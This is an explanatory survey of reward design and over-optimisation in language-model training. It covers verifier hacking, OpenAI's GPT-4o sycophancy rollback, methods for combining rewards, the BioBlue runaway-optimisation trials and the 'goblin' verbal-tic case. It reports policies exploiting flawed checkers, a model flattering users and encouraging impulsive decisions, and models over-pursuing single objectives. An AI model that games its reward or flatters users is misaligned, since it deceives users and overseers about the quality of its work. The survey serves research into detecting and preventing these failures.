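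In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) train one model to both solve problems and check solutions, and use the checks to filter out answers that are consistent but wrong. The model's checking accuracy rose from about 55% to over 85%, and it beat other label-free methods by 4.7% to 5.9% on maths tests. In both experiments the model did its own checking, so the results are better evidence for making checking a separate task than for using an outside verifier.

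A flawed outside checker becomes another proxy reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scored every output. In every repeated run, training against one of the weakened checkers led to a lower true reward than training against the exact checker. The policy exploited a second weakened checker even more.

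## Combining several reward signals so that none dominates

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o that produced the flattery Lambert describes. The updated model also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the update changed the balance between them.

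In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account from the following week, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It published neither the weights nor a comparison run without the new reward, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

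Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test required for launch measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive user results. Those results came partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just started to reward, so they were a poor check on whether training had over-optimised for those ratings.

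OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began a rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add flattery tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Neither account says that OpenAI would stop using ratings as a reward.

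In a more controlled comparison, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) varied the weight on a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a "Love" reaction, then tested the resulting models on live users. A moderate weight raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7% over the baseline, and a high weight raised it by 28%. A developer who looked only at the reactions would have chosen the high weight, but the models also started ending conversations unnecessarily, especially the one with the high weight.

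### What a plain sum allows

The simplest way to combine rewards is to add them. Suppose two answers have scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, each measured relative to a reference answer.

| Scores | Raw sum | Log-sigmoid of each score | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −2) | 3 | −0.01 and −2.13 | −2.13 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −0.31 and −0.31 | −0.63 |

The raw sum prefers the first answer, even though it is worse than the reference on harmlessness. The log-sigmoid sum prefers the second.

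Changing the weights solves the problem only for this pair. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness 1 − w, the second answer wins when w is below 0.43. But if the policy finds an answer that scores 28 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, the developer has to reduce w below 0.1. No fixed positive weight is low enough if one score can keep growing. If the developer adds the log-sigmoids of the scores instead, neither term can exceed zero, so an answer that scores −2 for harmlessness can never total more than −2.13, however helpful it seems.

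Wang and colleagues also justify adding log-sigmoids. Each sigmoid estimates the probability that the answer beats the reference on one criterion. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying these probabilities, which gives the probability that the answer beats the reference on every criterion. In the example, that probability is 0.99 × 0.12 = 0.12 for the first answer and 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 for the second.

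Multiplying is exact only if the judgements are independent given the prompt and answer. Helpfulness and harmlessness may still be correlated across answers. Without that independence, the second answer's true probability could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.73, but the first answer's still cannot exceed 0.12. The second answer therefore ranks higher either way, although the order of a closer pair might change.

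Adding ordinary sigmoids would also limit how much one criterion can contribute, but it would limit the penalty for failure too. An answer scoring (5, −10) would total 0.99 and beat one scoring (−0.1, −0.1), which would total 0.95. With log-sigmoids the totals are −10.0 and −1.5, so the second answer ranks higher. However, one badly mistaken low score can outweigh everything else in a log-sigmoid sum.

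Wang and colleagues used one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and compared the log-sigmoid sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, kept out of training, scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. The log-sigmoid sum won more often, both in best-of-n with up to 191 samples and in reinforcement learning. It was already ahead at low KL divergence, where the policy had little chance to exploit either reward, so the gain there probably came from requiring both qualities. At high divergence the gap grew much larger as the raw sum over-optimised.

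The larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the two used in training, so it may have shared some of their errors. The method still needs tuning, because the reference scores replace the weights in balancing the criteria. Lowering one criterion's reference score shifts more of the training to the other. For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues set the reference for helpfulness at the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores.

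### Equal weights and unequal influence

Rewards with equal weights can still have very different effects. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the first accounts for 99% of the variance of their sum. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that GRPO's normalisation cannot correct this imbalance if it is applied only to the sum.

*GDPO* (2026) therefore normalises each reward separately within a group of answers, adds the results, then normalises the total across the whole batch. This also preserves differences that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two answers and two pass-or-fail criteria. If one answer meets both criteria and the other meets neither, GRPO gives them advantages of 1 and −1. It gives the same advantages if the better answer meets only one criterion. Under GDPO, the totals before batch normalisation are ±2 in the first case and ±1 in the second.

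GRPO's limit on advantages now applies to each reward separately, so in a group of eight answers, no reward can contribute more than 2.65 times its weight to an answer's total. However, a reward that gives the answers nearly equal scores has as much influence as one that separates them clearly.

Even after normalisation, correlated rewards count for more, because they "raise each other's covariance with the aggregate" (*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, 2026). If three normalised rewards have equal weights, and two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other but none with the third, each of those two has a covariance of 1.8 with the total, against 1 for the third. A developer who adds several similar measures of user approval may therefore give approval more weight than intended. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO is still an implicit weighting, so conflicting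 preferences still interfere with one another.

Rubrics have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a judge model can correctly separate answers that meet a criterion from those that don't, yet leave a wider gap between their scores on some criteria than on others. If the judge's scores are 0.9 and 0.1 for one criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 for another, meeting the first raises the reward four times as much as meeting the second.

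### Gates and thresholds

A developer can also prevent success on one criterion from offsetting failure on another. Rubric rewards are usually weighted sums, so an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a gate before the sum, which gives an answer zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The gate is simple, but a prompt gives GRPO no learning signal if every answer in the group fails it.

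Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set a target for each reward instead. They call the value at which a higher reward starts to make the real result worse its *proxy point*, and train the policy to reach that value but not exceed it. The policy's main objective is to stay close to the reference model. With two rewards, it maximises

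−KL + μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂

The multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ act as weights, but training adjusts them continually:

μ ← μ + η(θ − v)

Here θ is the target for one reward, v is the policy's current average on it, and η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the average is below the target, which gives that reward more weight in training, and falls once the average passes the target.

In one version, μ-PPO, the multiplier cannot fall below zero. Training then stops raising a reward that has reached its target, but that reward can still drift upwards as training raises the other one. In another version, ξ-PPO, the multiplier can become negative, so training lowers a reward that has exceeded its target. The updates were noisy, so the team also passed the multipliers through a saturating curve that keeps their magnitude below 1.

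The method was tested on GPT-2, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. An average of other measures of text quality and diversity stood in for human judgement.

To find the proxy points, they first trained policies on each reward separately, without a KL penalty, and watched the evaluation score rise and then fall. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at different reward values from the separate runs, because the rewards were correlated. Targets taken from this joint peak worked better than targets found one reward at a time.

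Over five runs each, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO scored higher in evaluation than ordinary PPO with tuned fixed weights, and ξ-PPO scored slightly higher than μ-PPO. When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO. A third version, which maximised the weighted rewards while keeping each one below its target, did less well, probably because its updates were less stable.

The targets have to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the score rise faster at first but level off lower. Setting them 10% too high led to over-optimisation, because the policy kept optimising towards targets beyond the useful range.

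Finding the targets took ten runs, the same number the team allowed for tuning PPO's weights. If each search run lasts the usual 128,000 steps, the search and the final run together take about 1.4 million steps. The team also tried adjusting the targets during a single run of 256,000 steps, using a search method that checks the evaluation score at each new pair of targets. This gave strong results with much less training. But the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good pair, and in one run it settled on a local peak.

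All these methods need some access to the true goal or a good substitute for it. Wang and colleagues raise this as a limitation of the thresholds, although their own method also requires choosing reference scores. Each target also applies to an average, so a policy could meet a harmlessness target with many very safe answers and a few dangerous ones, whereas the log-sigmoid sum penalises each dangerous answer.

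### Targets that a model can overshoot

ξ-PPO treats too much of a reward as an error, much as the body treats a temperature above its normal range. Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that AI systems should have more goals of this kind. Each goal would have a range in which it is satisfied, so the system would have less reason to pursue any of them to extremes.

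*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep to such targets when the targets are simply described to them, without any training. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each played four simple text-based tasks, ten times per task, for 100 steps each time. At each step, the model saw the full history and a separate reward for each objective, then replied with one or two whole numbers.

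In the most revealing task, the model had to keep two independent quantities near 100. It could add to either one or leave it alone, while random changes lowered each by about 1 per step on average. The model earned 1 point for every unit it added. If a quantity was more than 10 away from its target, the model lost 10 points at each step for every unit of that distance.

Both models largely succeeded with a single quantity but often failed with two, usually after playing sensibly at first. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity within about 10 of its target but began adding ever larger amounts to the second. From step 31 it mostly raised the amount by 5 each time, from 15 up to 325. By step 99 the second quantity was 10,984 above its target. At that step, the model gained 325 points for the addition and lost 109,840 for the excess.

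At step 30 the second quantity was already 301 above its target, and waiting would have lowered it by only about 70 in the remaining steps. This may help explain why the models rarely recovered, but it does not explain why GPT-4o mini kept adding more when every unit increased the penalty.

Another task had no upper target. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two running totals, and each total earned less per unit as it grew. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku had totals of 149 and 151 after seven steps. From step 11 on, it gave all 10 units to the first total, and it finished with 1,076 and 154. By then, adding 10 units to the second total would have earned nearly seven times as much as adding them to the first. Explicitly telling the model to balance the two totals improved results but did not prevent every failure.

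Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, or developers may have trained them on plain sums of rewards, which often let a model score well enough by pursuing one objective and ignoring the rest. The experiments test neither explanation. Repeating the experiments without the history of past actions would help test the first.

The results also don't show how common the failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose report selected trials and no overall rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a separate post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, explains that averages hide the pattern because the failures start at different steps and affect different objectives. That is a good reason to read individual logs, but the researchers could still have counted the failed trials. Both models are also small and date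 from 2024, so a developer who wants to rely on a current model for this kind of balancing would need to repeat the test.

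## Checking a trained model for over-rewarded habits

A model can develop an unwanted habit even if every number in its training stays within bounds. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. ChatGPT increasingly used "goblin", "gremlin" and other creature words in its metaphors, and OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a playful style.

### The creature words

OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Staff checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include those in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look alarming at the time.

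After a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, a second investigation found that most of the mentions came from users of Nerdy, an optional personality whose system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in responses without it.

OpenAI then used its coding tool, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature-word outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI calls the rewards for creature metaphors "particularly high" but does not publish their size or the number of datasets. The number of datasets affects how strong the evidence is. For example, 16 datasets out of 21 would be 76.2%, and coin flips would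 give 16 or more 1.3% of the time.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI also tracked the words in training samples without that prompt. Their use grew by nearly the same proportion there as in samples with the prompt. The absolute increases could still differ greatly, since a tenfold rise takes 1% to 10% but 0.01% only to 0.1%. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post, reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality and fell by 3.2% under the default one. If those figures are right, the spread that OpenAI measured in training samples had not yet reached most users.

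### The loop through reused outputs

OpenAI explains the spread as a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain creature words.
3. The model produces those words more often during training.
4. Developers reuse its outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts.
5. The model trained on those examples produces the words even more readily.

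OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered such words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data included many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the exception to this instruction, "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction hides the habit without removing it from the model's weights.

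OpenAI published no comparison run without the reward or without the reused outputs, so the contribution of each is unknown. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced part of the effect by fine-tuning small models on answers containing "Goblin", using one system prompt per training run. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0% of answers under it and 39.4% under other prompts. When the prompt described a playful mentor, the word appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

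Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the habit without any system prompt, then taught it again under one of three other prompts. The average gap after the second stage was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. Creature words in ordinary fine-tuning data could help a later, personality-specific habit to spread. The researchers trained these models on examples instead of rewards, so the comparison with OpenAI's case is only approximate.

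Imitation alone usually does not strengthen a habit. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism and trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. When every model started from the original weights and only imitated text, the trait mostly persisted or faded. It grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of the 270 runs with free-form documents.

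Traits grew reliably under DPO when each round continued from the latest weights and trained the model to favour the latest model's answers over the original model's. Restarting each round from the original weights mostly stopped the growth. So in OpenAI's case, reused outputs probably carried the creature words from one model to the next, while the reward made them more common.

### Which bounds would have caught it

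OpenAI has not published the scale of the reward or the strength of its KL penalty. The following analysis, which is not part of its findings, suggests that the reward did not have to be large.

Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a creature word, the word adds 0.1 to the reward, and β is 0.1. Under the formula for the best policy, the odds of such an output rise by a factor of e^(0.1/0.1), or 2.7. If four successive models each start with the habits of the one before, the odds rise 55-fold, to about one output in 180. This adds at most 0.002 nats to the KL divergence within any one run and only 0.016 nats measured from the first model, so checking the divergence against a budget of several nats would not reveal the change.

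| Bound | Likely effect on the creature words |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on the reward | None, unless answers score above the ceiling even without the words |
| Centred sigmoid | Weakens the preference only among answers far from the reference score |
| Normalisation within a group | Can enlarge a small preference when the answers otherwise score alike |
| PPO's clip | Limits each update but not the total over many updates |
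| KL budget for one run | Almost none, because the words are rare |
| KL penalty measured without the Nerdy prompt | May limit the spread to other conversations |

Zhao and colleagues tested a penalty like the one in the last row. While teaching the goblin habit under the helpful-assistant prompt, they penalised any change in the answers the model gave without a system prompt. The habit remained under the training prompt, at 61.0%, but fell from 39.4% to 4.5% elsewhere. But if the starting model already has the habit, as GPT-5.5 probably did after fine-tuning, the penalty helps preserve it.

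Clean data can also weaken the loop. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that a relatively small share of real data stabilises repeated training on a model's own text, but that result concerns imitation. If the reward multiplies a rare habit by 2.7 in each generation, replacing 10% of the reused outputs with clean text still lets the habit grow about 2.4-fold per generation, and stopping the growth would take about 63% clean text.

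### Auditing the reward and the data

A developer can look for such habits by generalising OpenAI's investigation:

1. For the same task, compare the rewards of outputs with and without a feature.
2. Measure how often the feature appears under every system prompt, including those under which it earned no reward.
3. Search the next model's training data for it before training starts.
4. Remove both the reward and the examples it produced, then measure the feature again in the new model.

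The comparison in step 1 can mislead if the feature tends to accompany something else, for example if answers that mention goblins also contain better jokes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) deals with this by having a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature while keeping others, such as length, about the same. The reward model scores both versions, and people judge 100 such pairs for each feature. If the reward model prefers the rewritten version more often than people do, it relies too much on that feature.

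Someone also has to think of a feature before it can be counted. OpenAI counted goblins because one researcher had noticed them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead starts from 50 pairs of answers and generates possible reasons for the reward model's choices. It keeps a reason only if people preferred the answer the reward model did not choose and if editing the answers in both directions changes the scores as predicted. *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for patterns that predict which answer people chose. It found length thresholds, numbers of list items and counts of formatting markers, which a word search cannot express. On one part of the data, it tested 95 candidate patterns and found nothing, which could mean that no shortcut existed or that the candidates could not describe one.

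Step 2 needs large samples when a habit is rare. If one output in 10,000 contains a goblin, a check of 1,000 outputs will miss it 90% of the time. Counts should also be separate for each prompt, because an average over all conversations dilutes a habit concentrated in 2.5% of them.

Searching the data requires some judgement about context. OpenAI's search started with goblins and gremlins and also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter that deletes every creature word would also remove fairy tales and biology. Developers also have to remove the reward for the habit, because otherwise the next round of reinforcement learning can produce it again from clean data.

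### Habits that replace one another

Removing one rewarded habit can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from its reward. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Runs without the penalty showed neither the rise in confidence nor the fall in accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who tested only that and length would have counted the penalty as a success.

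Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true reward is known for every answer, because the outcome also depends on what the policy tends to write. They recommend testing a corrected reward with best-of-n or a short training run, on at least two different starting models, while tracking length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to show success. Even a full set of measurements would leave other habits unchecked.

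An audit should compare the new model with its predecessor on the same prompts and record answer length, sentence length, lists, headings, bold text and emojis. It should record sentence length separately because, in Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, a judge model still rated the text as fairly coherent after the sentences had become very short and repetitive.

Diversity measures can reveal collapse but can miss a habit. In the same DPO runs, the spread of likely next words at first increased as the traits grew, because the models found more ways to express them. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, can also mislead, since repetition makes text easy to predict. Roe and colleagues therefore also calculated it on short blocks without the preceding text. Perhaps few developers publish such checks. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), for instance, found no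 general measure of verbal tics in xAI's documentation for Grok 4.7.

### Refreshing the reward model

Audits find errors after training, while refreshing the reward model is meant to correct them as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that if a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's outputs is generally not the one that best fits the outputs of later policies, even with unlimited comparisons to train on.

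The new comparisons should include the current policy's outputs. One option is to sample two answers per prompt and label every pair. Another, used as a baseline in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is to train several reward models and label the pairs on which their predictions differ most. The baseline draws its candidates from both the current policy and a safe reference policy. Including older outputs could matter for a habit like the creature words, because once every new answer mentions a goblin, the reward model cannot learn to prefer answers without one by comparing only new answers.

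*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how refreshing the reward model too often wastes information in the labels, while waiting too long lets the policy reach outputs that the reward model scores unreliably.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured over-optimisation across four rounds of training. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and they trained a new proxy reward model and then a new policy. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the proxies had 70 million. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. When they restarted each policy from the original model, the fourth-round gold reward stayed positive beyond that point.

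Training the proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round, perhaps partly because it used more data. With small proxies, averaging the old and new reward models worked less well than training on all the comparisons, but combining their scores came close with proxies of 160 million parameters. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in the fourth.

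Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round rarely recovered once they had over-optimised, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the outputs. Their experiment and Roe and colleagues' DPO runs both support carrying the data forward and resetting the weights.

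In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every training step without new human labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's internal signals. After each policy update, it trains a small part of the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each prompt, treating them as preferred and rejected. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B trained with RLOO, which, like GRPO, needs no critic. Dialogue win rates are adjusted for length. The summarisation results come from a separate 2.8-billion-parameter model.

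| Reward model | Dialogue win rate | Summarisation win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Only the scoring layer refreshed | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 77.4% in one run and 78.6% in another. Refreshing the scoring layer alone helped much less on dialogue and made results worse on summaries. Huang and colleagues point out that the layer's labels come from the reward model's own scores, so it learns little new.

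R2M's labels also come from its own scores, which could reinforce a habit like the creature words. If the reward model scores answers with goblins slightly higher, those answers will be labelled as preferred more often, and training will widen the gap. Late in training, when the answers to a prompt score almost the same, an extra term in R2M's loss pushes their scores further apart. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors cancel out under this term, but a consistent bias toward one word is not random. They did not test the method on a reward model with a known bias of this kind.

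New human labels avoid that loop only if the labellers do not share the preference. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that policies and evaluators can develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other. People comparing single answers might well find one goblin charming each time, as OpenAI's staff did at first. The problem is visible only across many answers, so to judge it, labellers would need to see a batch of outputs from the same model or the counts from an audit.
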